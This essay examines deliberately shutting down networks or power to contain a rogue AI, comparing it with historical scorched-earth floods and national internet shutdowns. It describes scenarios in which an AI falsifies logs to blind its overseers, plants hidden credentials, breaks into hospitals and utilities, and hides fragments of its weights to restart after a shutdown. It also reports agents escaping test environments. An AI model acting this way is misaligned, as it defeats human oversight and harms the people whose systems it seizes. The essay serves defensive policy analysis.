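# Shutting Down Our Own Infrastructure to Slow a Rogue AI, and What It Would Cost People

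## What a rogue AI needs to run, and the case for cutting it off

If a copy of an AI system were doing damage from computers its developer could not reach, officials might consider cutting the networks it communicates over or the electricity its computers draw. Hospitals, banks and waterworks use the same networks and electricity. This would be a self-inflicted shutdown, in which a society deliberately closes or destroys infrastructure it depends on to keep an adversary from using it. Retreating armies have done this by burning their own crops, and governments have done it by switching off their own country's internet during protests. Research on doing it to stop an AI is new, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, dates most of the directly relevant work to the preceding year.

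*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a case of middling severity. A mid-sized firm licenses a model from its developer, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted system or the machines. Over several weeks, the system gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates extra login credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach, and it extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It also gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer cannot stop the system and the firm has no reason to try, so the remaining option is to cut the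 data center's network connections or power.

### Rogue AI and loss of control

Loss of control occurs when human oversight no longer constrains an AI system. A rogue AI is a system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users. These are close to the definitions Vermeer (2025) adopts in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organization RAND. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, add that the consequences must be unintended and potentially catastrophic. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, whose wording Gruetzemacher adopts, covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If a company can end an incident by switching off its own machines, the incident may meet Vermeer's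 definition for some hours or days, but it never meets the Safety Report's. This is one reason people can disagree about whether anyone lost control in the same event.

Neither term implies malice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system may seek resources or continued operation only because these help it complete another task, and that whether it does depends on the system and its constraints. Colgan and colleagues also distinguish loss of control from misuse by a person and from ordinary breakdown, because in those two cases authorities can find an owner and order them to act.

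In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio notes "profound disagreements among AI scientists" about how likely a dangerous loss of control is. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, argues in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that the debate about switching AI off feeds the misleading idea of a machine with a will of its own. He sees people's growing dependence on such systems as the more concrete risk. This dependence matters even to someone who takes rogue AI seriously, because the more people depend on a system, the more they lose when they cut it off.

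### What a running AI depends on

A trained AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. The file does nothing until a computer loads it into memory and performs an enormous number of multiplications and additions with the weights for each fragment of text it produces. The chips and computing time this takes are called compute. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run a copy of the model, and copying the file does not affect the original.

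An AI agent consists of a model and a program that calls it repeatedly and lets its output operate tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model and the program can run on different computers. If the program is running on someone else's server but still sends each request to the developer's computers, the developer can still refuse the next request. Stopping an agent is harder when the model's weights are on machines outside the developer's control, whether because they were stolen, shared under a license like the one in the Brown scenario, or published by the developer.

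Most large models run in data centers, buildings full of networked computers that usually have their own batteries and generators for backup. Their electricity normally comes from the grid, the power plants and transmission and distribution lines that also supply everyone else in the region. A chip stops computing as soon as it loses electricity, but the model's weights stay on the disk, and the machine can start the model again when the power returns.

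The internet joins these sites to one another and to the rest of the world. It consists of many separately owned networks that pass each other's traffic, with few central points whose failure would stop the whole internet. If it goes down, a model on a machine that still has electricity can keep computing and acting on whatever that machine controls directly, but it cannot send its weights to new machines, exchange messages with other copies, or reach the outside systems it was attacking. Vermeer gives the AI's spread and coordination as the two reasons for considering an internet shutdown.

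Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI: data centers, networks, power generation and distribution, factories and other production, and autonomous robots. He holds that an AI needs all five to function at global scale but can survive in one place or region with only some of them. Losing power would affect it immediately, while losing chip factories would matter only as machines wore out and nobody could replace them.

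AI's dependence on physical hardware has long encouraged people who want to govern it. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* quotes an academic and industry paper that calls AI compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". That description fits training a large model better than running one. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting AI in data centers. They give monitoring or restricting consumer computers their lowest rating for available technology, which they reserve for measures that lack even a working prototype.

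### Off switch, denial and eradication

An ordinary off switch lets a developer or operator stop its own system. Vermeer told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that this is probably trivial at a local level: "You literally unplug a cable." It works when the operator controls the machines and knows which ones run the system. To make the switch more robust, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in the same article that each data-center chip could require a regular signal from the authorities and halt whenever the signal stops, even if the cause is a communication failure.

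Eradication, at the other extreme, means removing every copy. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, discussed the case of an AI spreading a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He told AFP, in an article carried by NDTV, that defenders would have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device".

A self-inflicted shutdown is a form of denial, which means keeping an adversary from using a resource without defeating the adversary. Vermeer concludes that the most effective kind of internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it, and that people would then have to organize the eradication without the internet. Gruetzemacher also divides the response into containment and what he calls threat neutralization, and warns that lifting containment before the threat is neutralized returns the situation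 to where it began.

Gruetzemacher gives an example of how an AI might prepare for the end of a shutdown. Beforehand, it splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the news shows that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the model and starts it with instructions written in advance. The model would run slowly, but it would have learned from the first attempt. Gruetzemacher thinks the surest remedy is to leave the network off and replace the equipment, but that societies would do this only after harm of nearly existential size. The example is hypothetical, and the AI would need many stolen credentials. It does show that switching things back on is itself dangerous, and that the value of a shutdown lies in what people manage to do while it lasts.

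A shutdown also differs from an off switch in who it harms. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. The lowest disrupts at most a single data center, the middle cuts networks and computing sites selectively or broadly, and the highest closes critical infrastructure such as power and production. The harm becomes self-inflicted once the cut reaches people who have nothing to do with the AI. In the Brown scenario, that could happen within one building if the data center has other tenants.

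### How the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026 most of this was hypothetical. In July of that year, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, or network of hijacked computers.

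Legislators responded with several bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. California's governor also told an expert panel to study a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, the best known of the bills, would require large developers to keep the ability to stop their own systems. Vermeer told Hall that local measures of that kind could have been enough for the incidents of 2026. Cutting off infrastructure that the public depends on is meant for a worse case, in which those measures have failed or come too late.

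### The argument in five premises

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about paths to catastrophe, insist that each step needs its own support, because evidence for one does not carry over to the next. The same discipline suits the case for a shutdown. Spelled out, the case is that people should cut off infrastructure they depend on if all of the following hold:

1. The AI depends on infrastructure that people can switch off.
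2. People can switch it off before the AI has spread beyond it or adapted to its loss.
3. Little enough of the infrastructure stays usable afterward.
4. The shutdown hurts people less than the harm it prevents, and people can hold out longer than the AI can.
5. Someone with authority decides in time, on adequate evidence.

An AI undoubtedly needs chips and electricity, but the first premise also assumes that people can switch them off, which is doubtful. Vermeer's most extreme cases involve an AI that can survive and function without human maintainers, and such a system might control its own power supply and robots to guard it. Today's systems run in facilities that people own and staff, so the premise is strongest now and weakens with each task that people hand over to AI.

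Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown, and they write that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow window in which a capable system has just become independent but still relies on identifiable machines. That window can close before anyone starts to deliberate, during the detection lag, which is the time between an AI's first unauthorized act and its discovery by people able to respond.

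How much infrastructure can be left usable after a shutdown depends on the aim. Gruetzemacher expects that a partial network cut would disrupt a rogue AI's activity but probably not stop its spread around the world. That could be enough for officials who want a week to find and clean the machines the AI occupies, but it would not be enough for officials who want to stop it outright.

A shutdown must damage the AI's ability to reach its objectives more than it damages humanity's efforts to survive. Vermeer makes this point about the most drastic option he examines, detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics. People need water within days and many patients need powered equipment within hours, but a copy of the AI's weights on a disk stays intact without power. Waiting therefore harms the AI more than people only if the AI must keep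 running to do its harm, or if people use the pause to find the copies. Gruetzemacher thinks the widest shutdowns would probably affect billions of people through disrupted medical care, food and water, and he would reserve them for imminent human disempowerment.

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher would require very high confidence before shutting down critical infrastructure, but acknowledges that this confidence may not come quickly. Colgan and colleagues list four ways earlier and gentler measures can fail: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the AI has turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or nobody can agree soon enough that control is gone. They argue that an adversarial system would try to cause all four.

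The premises depend on one another, so multiplying their odds would mislead. If they were independent, five premises at 80 percent each would have about a one in three chance of all holding. For example, waiting for better evidence gives the AI more time to spread, and a wider cut leaves fewer gaps but hurts more people. Preparation can help with several premises at once: stocks of food and medicine reduce the harm from a shutdown, and Gruetzemacher expects that officials who know the harm to be manageable will be readier to order one. Lowering the goal from stopping the AI to delaying it also makes an incomplete shutdown acceptable, but then only the delay can justify the deaths and losses.

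## Scorched earth and deliberate flooding to slow an invader

Scorched earth means destroying one's own crops, buildings or works so that an invader cannot use them. Writers also use the term for armies that burn enemy country, as Union generals did in Georgia and the Shenandoah Valley during the American Civil War, but those generals did not depend on what they burned. Flooding one's own land is a similar tactic that blocks the ground an invader's soldiers, guns and trains must cross. A modern version would be a country disabling its chip factories before an invader could seize them.

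Whether these tactics work depends first on how the invader supplies itself. Napoleon's armies lived largely off the villages they marched through, which freed them from slow supply wagons and let them outpace their enemies. This suited crowded, fertile western and central Europe. It worked badly in Spain and Russia, where there was less to take, and failed when an army had to march back along a road it had already stripped. An army that carries its own food loses much less when the defender burns the fields.

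The defender also needs somewhere to retreat to and a use for the time it gains. A delay helps if reinforcements are on the way, if the invader weakens as it waits, or if the government can move out of reach. If the invader can use the same weeks to bring up supplies or find another route, the defender may have ruined its land for nothing. Five cases from the past two centuries met these conditions to different degrees.

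### Russia, 1812

Napoleon crossed the Neman River into the Russian Empire on 24 June 1812. Between 600,000 and 685,000 men took part in the invasion. The outnumbered Russian armies retreated for weeks, burning stores of grain and fodder as they went. Historians still disagree about how much of this they planned and how much came from avoiding a battle they expected to lose. The Russians fought one major battle at Borodino on 7 September, then withdrew again. Napoleon entered Moscow on 14 September, 82 days after he crossed the border.

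Fires began that day and burned until 18 September, destroying 6,496 of the city's 9,151 houses. Many historians hold the governor, Count Rostopchin, responsible, since he had sent the city's fire pumps away, but looters and careless soldiers may have started some of the fires in the largely wooden city. Napoleon waited in Moscow for 36 days for Tsar Alexander to make peace, but Alexander did not answer him. Napoleon had about 100,000 soldiers with him. Many of the others were guarding his flanks and long supply line, but disease, hunger, desertion and battle had removed a great number. He left on 19 October and tried to retreat through country the armies had not yet stripped, but the Russians blocked him at Maloyaroslavets and he had to go back the way he had come. By mid-December his army had collapsed.

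Napoleon still reached Moscow, but the retreat left his army too small and too badly fed to stay, while the Russians gathered recruits and rebuilt theirs. The peasants along the road lost their harvest and their homes, and most of Moscow's roughly 250,000 inhabitants fled. Many left only at the last moment because Rostopchin had assured them that the army would defend the city. Thousands of wounded Russian soldiers stayed behind, and many died in the fire. Nobody made a reliable count of the civilian dead.

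### Samori Ture and the French, 1891 to 1898

Samori Ture was a Muslim ruler whose state covered parts of present-day Guinea, Mali, Sierra Leone and Côte d'Ivoire. France began a major campaign against him in March 1891. His soldiers had modern rifles but could not hold fixed positions against French artillery, so he began emptying and burning each district before he gave it up. He made the inhabitants come with him and moved his whole state eastward. French columns depended on local grain and porters, and they found neither in the burned districts.

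French soldiers captured Samori on 29 September 1898, seven and a half years after the campaign began. Burned villages explain only part of that delay. Nearly two of those years were a lull between two wars, and France was also fighting elsewhere in West Africa. Samori used the time to conquer new territory in what is now northern Côte d'Ivoire and to look for weapons. Moving there also took him away from the coastal traders in Sierra Leone who had sold him rifles.

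He therefore lost part of his means of resistance through the delay, and it also harmed the people whose land he moved into. His army conquered them and sold captives for horses and guns. No one knows how many died. By 1898 the French and the British held most of the country around him. He turned west through the hills toward Liberia, where food ran out and many of his followers starved or deserted. His retreat had worked as long as there was unconquered land ahead, and France lost little by waiting.

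### The Yser, 1914

By October 1914 the German army had pushed the Belgian army almost out of Belgium. About 52,000 Belgian soldiers, with some French and British help, held a line along the Yser, a small river that reaches the sea at Nieuwpoort. Much of the land behind it is polder, low ground that stays dry only because sluices let its water out at low tide and keep the sea out at high tide. Local waterway workers, among them the skipper Hendrik Geeraert, showed Belgian engineers how to flood it. They opened the gates as the tide rose and shut them before it fell.

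Belgian soldiers blocked the culverts under a railway embankment, so water collected on the German side. Over several nights at the end of October, a shallow lake about a mile wide spread south toward Diksmuide. The German troops who had crossed the Yser found water rising behind them and withdrew, and the battle ended on 31 October. The front there hardly moved until 1918.

For four years, the flood protected a position that the Belgians had been close to losing. France and Britain kept the Channel ports beyond it, and Belgium kept a strip of its own country. The fighting in the battle killed about 3,500 Belgian soldiers and wounded 15,000. The water killed few people, if any, because shelling had already driven most of the inhabitants away, but their villages were destroyed. At Keiem, near Diksmuide, only three damaged houses still stood at the end of the war, after flooding and four years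 on the front line.

### The Yellow River, 1938

The Chinese government's breach of the Yellow River dikes is the largest of the five cases and the most disputed. By the end of 1937 Japan had taken Shanghai and the capital, Nanjing, and Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government had moved to Wuhan. In early June 1938 Japanese troops were approaching Zhengzhou, where the railway along the river met the line south to Wuhan. Nationalist leaders feared that if Zhengzhou fell, Wuhan would follow within days and China might have to surrender, according to Oxford historian Micah Muscolino's *Yellow River flood, 1938-47*.

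After two failed attempts to breach the dike, soldiers dug through it by hand at Huayuankou, north of Zhengzhou. The river poured out on 9 June, when the Japanese were less than 50 kilometers away. It spread southeast over a flat plain of farm villages, advancing about 16 kilometers a day. Many families were slow to leave because their wheat was ripe or newly cut. Summer rains raised the river further, and it flowed over the plain until workers closed the breach in March 1947. Postwar investigators found that water had covered 35 percent of the farmland in 44 counties, about 1.3 million hectares.

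How much the breach gained China depends on the comparison. Dutch, a geoscientist, calls it a marginal success in *The Largest Act of Environmental Warfare in History*. The Japanese changed their plan, moved up the Yangtze River instead of down the railway, and took Wuhan in October 1938. Dutch judges that they were "barely even delayed" beyond their original schedule, and adds that the flood protected their flank while they regrouped. Some of the scholars Muscolino cites compare October with what would have happened if Zhengzhou had fallen in June, and credit the flood with postponing the loss of Wuhan by several months. Dutch accepts that the Chinese gained time to withdraw their forces and move the capital to Chongqing, so the two sides are closer than "barely even delayed" implies.

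The government used the time. The China Project's *Breaching the Yellow River and the horrors of war* (2023) credits the delay with allowing the evacuation up the Yangtze and the continuation of the war. MacKinnon's *Wuhan, 1938* (2008) treats the city's ten-month stand as a turning point. But much of that stand came before the flood, and the Chinese army had already delayed the Japanese for nearly five months by fighting at Xuzhou. The flood was one of several reasons China was still in the war in 1939, and no one can say how much it contributed.

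Even careful estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of two. A government study published in 1948 estimated 893,303 dead and 3,911,354 displaced in Henan, Anhui and Jiangsu. Edgerton-Tarpley (2016), in *Between War and Water*, gives more than 800,000 dead. Critics of the government figure object that its compilers did not explain how they counted and had to approximate the number for Anhui, the province with the most deaths. Later Chinese researchers put the total between 400,000 and 500,000. World's Water's *China floods Yellow River to defend from Japan* gives a range from "tens of thousands" to "one million". The lowest figures probably count only people who drowned in the first weeks, which researchers estimate at 30,000 to 89,000. Hunger and disease killed most of the others over the following months and years, and some of them might have died in the war even without the flood.

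Dutch tested an official total of 844,000 deaths in two ways. About 13 million people lived in the affected counties, so the total implies that roughly 6 percent of them died. Engineers predict that floods arriving without warning kill anywhere from almost nobody in shallow water to more than a third of people in deeper water. The total falls within that range, but so would 400,000 deaths. Dutch's better comparison is with the 1975 dam failures on a tributary of the Huai River, which affected 11 million people. An estimated 26,000 people drowned and 145,000 died of epidemics and famine, even though officials tried to warn residents and sent soldiers to help. A toll several times higher is plausible for a flood that came in wartime, with little warning or relief, and kept returning for years. Even the lower estimates make the breach one of the deadliest acts by a government against its own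 people to stop an enemy.

The commanders knew the flood would be terrible, and The China Project quotes them acknowledging that "the sacrifice will be great". According to Dutch, who draws on the historian Diana Lary, they seem to have given little thought to how far the water would go. They warned only people close to the breach, because a public warning would have led the Japanese to hurry. Afterward the government blamed Japanese bombers and staged a film of the supposed attack. When the truth came out after 1945, officials said the dead had sacrificed themselves for the nation, though nobody had given them the choice.

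### The Irpin, 2022

Russian forces invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and advanced on Kyiv from the northwest. The Irpin, a small river that runs into the Kyiv Reservoir, lay between them and the city. The reservoir stands higher than the river, so Soviet engineers had built a dam at Kozarovychi to keep it from spilling back over the drained floodplain. The Ukrainian army breached the dam on 26 February. Water from the reservoir ran up the valley and covered more than 2,800 hectares of fields and marsh, along with parts of the villages of Kozarovychi and Demydiv.

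The Ukrainians also destroyed bridges, which left the Russians few places to cross. One crossing was near the village of Moshchun, where the Russians fought from 5 to 21 March but failed to break through. By 28 March Ukrainian forces had retaken the town of Irpin, and Russia soon gave up its attack on the capital. The flood was one of several reasons. Russian columns were also short of fuel and food, and Ukrainian artillery and infantry defended the river line. For about a month, the flood narrowed the front that the outnumbered Ukrainians had to cover while they mobilized and foreign weapons arrived.

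Demydiv had about 3,700 inhabitants in 2006. Water stood in some of its houses, cellars and gardens for weeks or months, and the people living there waited a long time for repairs. The fighting around the Irpin killed many more people than the flooding did.

### Why the cost differed so much

The Yellow River flood covered more than 400 times as much land as the Irpin flood, and that land fed millions of people. The Belgians and the Ukrainians flooded narrow strips that were already front lines or about to become them, and that their armies could do without. In 1812 the Russians destroyed food that people needed, but the government still had the harvests of provinces that Napoleon never reached. In Henan and Anhui, the farmers who depended on the flooded fields had no other fields to go to.

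Control over a flood mattered as much as its size. At Nieuwpoort the engineers could raise the water with one tide and hold it there with the gates, and they knew from long practice how high it would rise. Ukraine's flood spread through a small valley whose former shape people knew. Chinese soldiers cut the bank of a huge river just before its annual flood and could not close the gap again. By Dutch's account, as many as 350,000 people worked at one time on the repairs in 1946 and 1947. The Song dynasty's experience with the same river should have been a warning. It cut the levees in 1128 to stop an invader, and the river settled into a new course that became the border, leaving a large tract of land on the enemy's side.

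How well these tactics worked also depended on the enemy's alternatives. On the Yser, the Germans had the sea on one side of the flood and could get around the other side only by attacking at Ypres, where the French and British held them. When the Japanese lost their railway route in 1938, their navy and the Yangtze gave them another within weeks. The French in West Africa had no need to hurry, so burned villages only delayed them in catching Samori.

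The people who lost their homes took no part in the decision in any of these cases, and those who gave the orders usually lived somewhere else. In Belgium, local men helped carry out the flooding, and most residents had already left. The Ukrainian army acted on the third day of an invasion, which left little time to consult the villages, though some residents later told reporters that they accepted the loss. Muscovites heard that the army would defend them, and most of the Chinese farmers heard nothing.

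A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids armies to destroy food, crops and water supplies that civilians need to survive. A country defending its own territory against invasion may still destroy them on land it controls when imperative military necessity requires it, which leaves its government to decide how much its own people can bear.

### Testing the comparison with AI

Hungry soldiers die, desert or fall ill, so Napoleon's army shrank every week and could not get those men back. A power cut does no comparable lasting damage to an AI, because its weights survive on disk. Cutting its electricity therefore delays it, as flooding a valley delays an army, but does not wear it down as burning a harvest would.

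Belgium could keep its flood in place for four years because it did not need those fields to survive. No country could leave its electricity grid off for nearly that long. Operators can in principle reverse a power or network cut on purpose, which is an advantage over the Yellow River breach, but doing so is safe only once people have dealt with the AI's copies.

Scorched earth also trades space for time, which requires a front line and somewhere behind it to retreat to. Samori's state fell when it had nowhere left to retreat. Copies of a rogue AI could run in many countries at once, including on machines inside the area that the defenders wanted to protect. A country that disconnected itself before any copy arrived would have something like a front line, but it would be hard to prove that none had arrived. The closest equivalent to territory behind the line would be whatever can work without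 the network or the grid, such as a hospital with generators and paper records or a region that can run its own power plants in isolation. People would have to set these up beforehand.

The most serious difference is how much the defender depends on what it shuts down. The Russian army needed grain as much as the French did, but it was retreating toward its own supplies. A country that shuts down its internet has no second one to fall back on. A shutdown wide enough to reach a well-spread AI would put much of the public in the position of the Henan farmers, who depended on the land their government flooded to slow the enemy.

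A shutdown would also involve secrecy, as the 1938 flood did. Announcing it in advance would give people time to fill water tanks and move patients, but it would give an AI that reads the news time to copy itself elsewhere. Permanent preparations, such as stocks of food and medicine or regular drills, would remove part of this conflict, because they would reveal that a shutdown was possible without revealing the day. The Nationalist government had made no such preparations on the plain.

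The comparison does support a narrower cut. In the scenario by Colgan and colleagues, the AI runs in one known data center. Disconnecting it would be closer to flooding the Irpin valley, because it would affect a limited area and few bystanders and would block a route the adversary had not yet found a way around. An AI that has spread to unknown machines is like the Japanese army, which had other routes open to it. Closing the AI's other routes would mean widening the cut, and officials could not be sure they had found them all.

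## National internet shutdowns, their speed, gaps and costs

Governments have cut off their own people's internet hundreds of times, mostly to control crowds. Feldstein's report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists suppressing mass protests and preventing election losses among their aims. In *Emboldened Offenders, Endangered Communities*, the digital rights group Access Now counted 74 shutdowns during protests in 24 countries in 2024, the most it had recorded in any year. The engineers who carried out these shutdowns faced a practical problem similar to that of slowing a rogue AI, since they had to disconnect millions of machines quickly and leave few gaps.

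### How a government cuts a country's internet

Routers at the edge of each network on the internet send neighboring networks a list of the address blocks they can reach, and the neighbors pass it on until routers around the world have a route to those addresses. Engineers call these messages route announcements. If a provider withdraws its announcements, its cables still work, but the rest of the world no longer has a route to its customers. An engineer can do this by changing a few lines in a router's settings.

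A provider can also leave its route announcements in place and set its routers to discard the data that arrives. This is harder to detect from outside because the country still appears on the world's routing maps. Mobile operators can switch off data service, with or without voice calls. People could also unplug the equipment, but they would have to travel to sites that may be far apart.

A government can only shut down a country's internet quickly if a small number of companies carry the traffic and have to obey it. In Libya, one state-owned network carried nearly all traffic in 2011, and 12 of the country's 13 address blocks disappeared from the internet within minutes during its first shutdown that February. In 2012 the measurement company Renesys found that 61 countries had only one or two providers linking them to the outside world, while 32 countries, including the United States, had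 more than 40. The United States has thousands of separately run networks, many with their own links abroad, so a shutdown order there would have to reach far more operators, some of whom would probably contest it in court.

### Egypt, 2011

When large protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011, the Egyptian government first blocked Twitter. It then appears to have ordered providers to shut down their international connections, as James Cowie of Renesys wrote that evening in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011). Vodafone, a mobile operator, said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. The telecom regulator still had a strong hold over licensed companies after a decade of liberalization, according to the analyst Craig Labovitz in Network Computing's *Egypt Takes $90 Million Hit From Internet Blackout*. Most of the undersea cables also led to one exchange building in Cairo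 that the state telecom company controlled.

Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown from public routing records in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. At 10 p.m. Cairo time on 27 January, routers worldwide had routes to 2,928 Egyptian address blocks. About 240 disappeared over the next two hours. Shortly after midnight, some 2,500 more disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 1:30 a.m. 176 remained, or 6 percent. The government also suspended mobile phone service, though voice calls returned the next day.

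Nearly half of the surviving blocks belonged to Noor Data Networks, the only provider that seemed unaffected, according to CircleID (2011). Noor's customers included the stock exchange and several large banks, and people speculated that the government had spared it for their sake. On the evening of 31 January, all 83 of its blocks vanished almost at once. Eubanks (2011), in *Connectivity status for Egypt*, told other network operators that the stock exchange's website also appeared to be down.

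Some Egyptians reached the internet by dialing into modems abroad over landlines. Others left voice messages on foreign phone numbers, and a service by Google and Twitter posted the messages online. Internet access returned on 2 February, five days after the cut, and engineers restored more than 2,500 address blocks in under half an hour. The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt seem to have worked throughout, because the government cut off only Egypt's own connections.

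Dainotti and colleagues also tracked malicious software during the shutdown by watching a large range of unused internet addresses, which receive only stray traffic, much of it from infected computers searching for others to infect. Egyptian machines infected with the Conficker worm kept sending such probes, because some networks could still send data out but not receive it. Machines in a botnet, by contrast, wait for orders from a controller. On 31 January a botnet began a coordinated scan of the internet from thousands of machines around the world. Its Egyptian machines appear to have missed the order, and they joined in after the connection returned.

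A shutdown would affect copies of a rogue AI that relied on messages from one another much as it affected the botnet. A copy that already had its instructions, or could work out its own, would be more like the worm, which kept sending after routes were withdrawn. The botnet's machines were ready for use as soon as the routes came back.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown cost the country about $90 million, or $18 million a day. According to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011), the blocked services made up 3 to 4 percent of economic output. Egypt's annual output was about $220 billion, and 3 percent of that is about $18 million a day. CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011) calls the total a minimum because it includes lost telecom and internet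 revenue but not losses in e-commerce, tourism and call centers. The OECD also expected foreign companies to be warier of investing in Egypt afterward.

### Whether shutdowns disperse crowds

The cut did not end the protests. On 28 January they spread from Tahrir Square to neighborhoods all over Cairo, and by 6 p.m. the government had called in the army to replace the police. *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) argues that the cut helped spread the protests because people who had been following events from a distance began to organize locally.

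His earlier paper used a threshold model, which Slee (2011) summarized in a skeptical review. In the model, a few people start protesting on their own, and others join once enough of the people around them have joined. Suppose a woman will march when a third of her contacts are marching. If she is in touch with 30 people by phone, she waits for ten of them to march, but if the phones fail and she can see only three neighbors, she needs only one. A shutdown can also stop a protest in this model, because she may see nobody marching.

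The Cairo protests don't show which effect is stronger, because 28 January was a Friday and activists had already called for mass protests after midday prayers. Studies of other shutdowns have conflicting results. Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* found that shutdowns in India pushed people from non-violent tactics toward violent ones, which need less coordination, while their effect on peaceful protest was highly inconsistent. Ruohonen's *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (2021) found fewer protests where governments used shutdowns, but it is hard to separate the effect of shutdowns from that of other repression when comparing countries.

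In Bangladesh in July 2024, images of police shooting the student Abu Sayeed drew more people into the streets than the many more deaths during the later curfew and internet shutdown, according to *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025). Images were harder to share by then, though the curfew must also have kept people at home. The movement still brought down the government in August. Officials who cut the internet to stop an AI should therefore not assume the shutdown will prevent unrest, especially if people have to go out to look for news, relatives or cash.

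### Afghanistan, 2025

On 29 September 2025 the Taliban government cut off internet access in Afghanistan, a country of more than 40 million people. Several provinces had already lost their fiber-optic service that month. The national cut took effect in stages over several hours, and the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 1 percent of its usual level. Mobile calls failed too, because the phone companies carried them over the same fiber.

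Airlines canceled flights at Kabul, and banks could not process payments. The shutdown came a month after an earthquake in the east had killed more than 2,000 people, and UN staff went back to radios and a few satellite links. The UN mission warned that people had less access to medical care and to money from relatives abroad. Service returned on 1 October, after about 48 hours.

Officials had said the earlier provincial cuts were meant to prevent immorality. After the national cut, the government denied having banned the internet and blamed worn-out cables. Whatever the cause, the country had almost no separate system to fall back on. The outage was among the shortest of the national cuts.

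### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran's government has spent more than a decade preparing to disconnect the country from the global internet. Its Telecommunication Infrastructure Company runs the main international gateway, and a separate domestic network connects government offices and essential services. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, officials cut most internet access for about a week. A government spokeswoman said that cyberattacks had disrupted banks and that the enemy controlled many of its drones over the internet, so part of the stated purpose was to keep machines off the network.

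Two longer shutdowns followed in 2026, from 8 to 25 January and from 1 March to 26 May. The second lasted 86 days, the longest known national shutdown in Iran's history according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026). The study used daily scans of the internet and its own probes from five cities abroad. On 1 March, 99 percent of the Iranian addresses on the scanners' list stopped responding. By late March the scans found 10,000 to 11,000 machines, about 1 percent of the number in early January.

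Much of what remained was infrastructure. The largest group belonged to a mobile operator's core network, and others belonged to hosting companies, the state's main data lines and the gateway itself. Address records placed several more in Iran, but their traffic ran through foreign networks instead of the gateway. One Iranian video company had a third of its address blocks on a British delivery network, and the gateway's operators could not block those without disrupting the delivery network's other customers. An AI would most likely be running at a hosting company, so a gap that hardly helps the public could still be useful to an AI.

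Observers abroad also had trouble measuring the cut. In 2019 Iranian engineers withdrew many route announcements, but by 2022 they left them in place and discarded the traffic at the gateway. In 2026 the country therefore looked almost normal in routing data alone. After each restoration, the scans found about 3.6 times as many machines as before the shutdowns. Most were fake, because a device at the gateway was sending identical empty replies on behalf of addresses, including some that cannot belong to any machine. Officials trying to confirm that they had cut off an AI could not rely on a single measurement either.

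Satellite links were another gap because they bypass the national gateway, and Iranians had smuggled in terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) examines these and other ways around the censorship, including apps that pass messages from phone to phone. Police searched for the dishes. In January, users and digital rights researchers also reported that jamming had degraded Starlink connections, badly in some areas and less in others. A jammer near the ground covers only a limited area, so jamming a country of Iran's size takes many of them.

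In January, security forces killed thousands of protesters, according to human rights groups, while families had few ways to reach one another or send evidence abroad. Good Authority's *In dozens of countries, governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression* describes a wider link between shutdowns and state violence. Lost connectivity did not directly cause those killings, but the lack of witnesses is one of the last harms that people outside a country notice.

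### Tigray, 2020 to 2023

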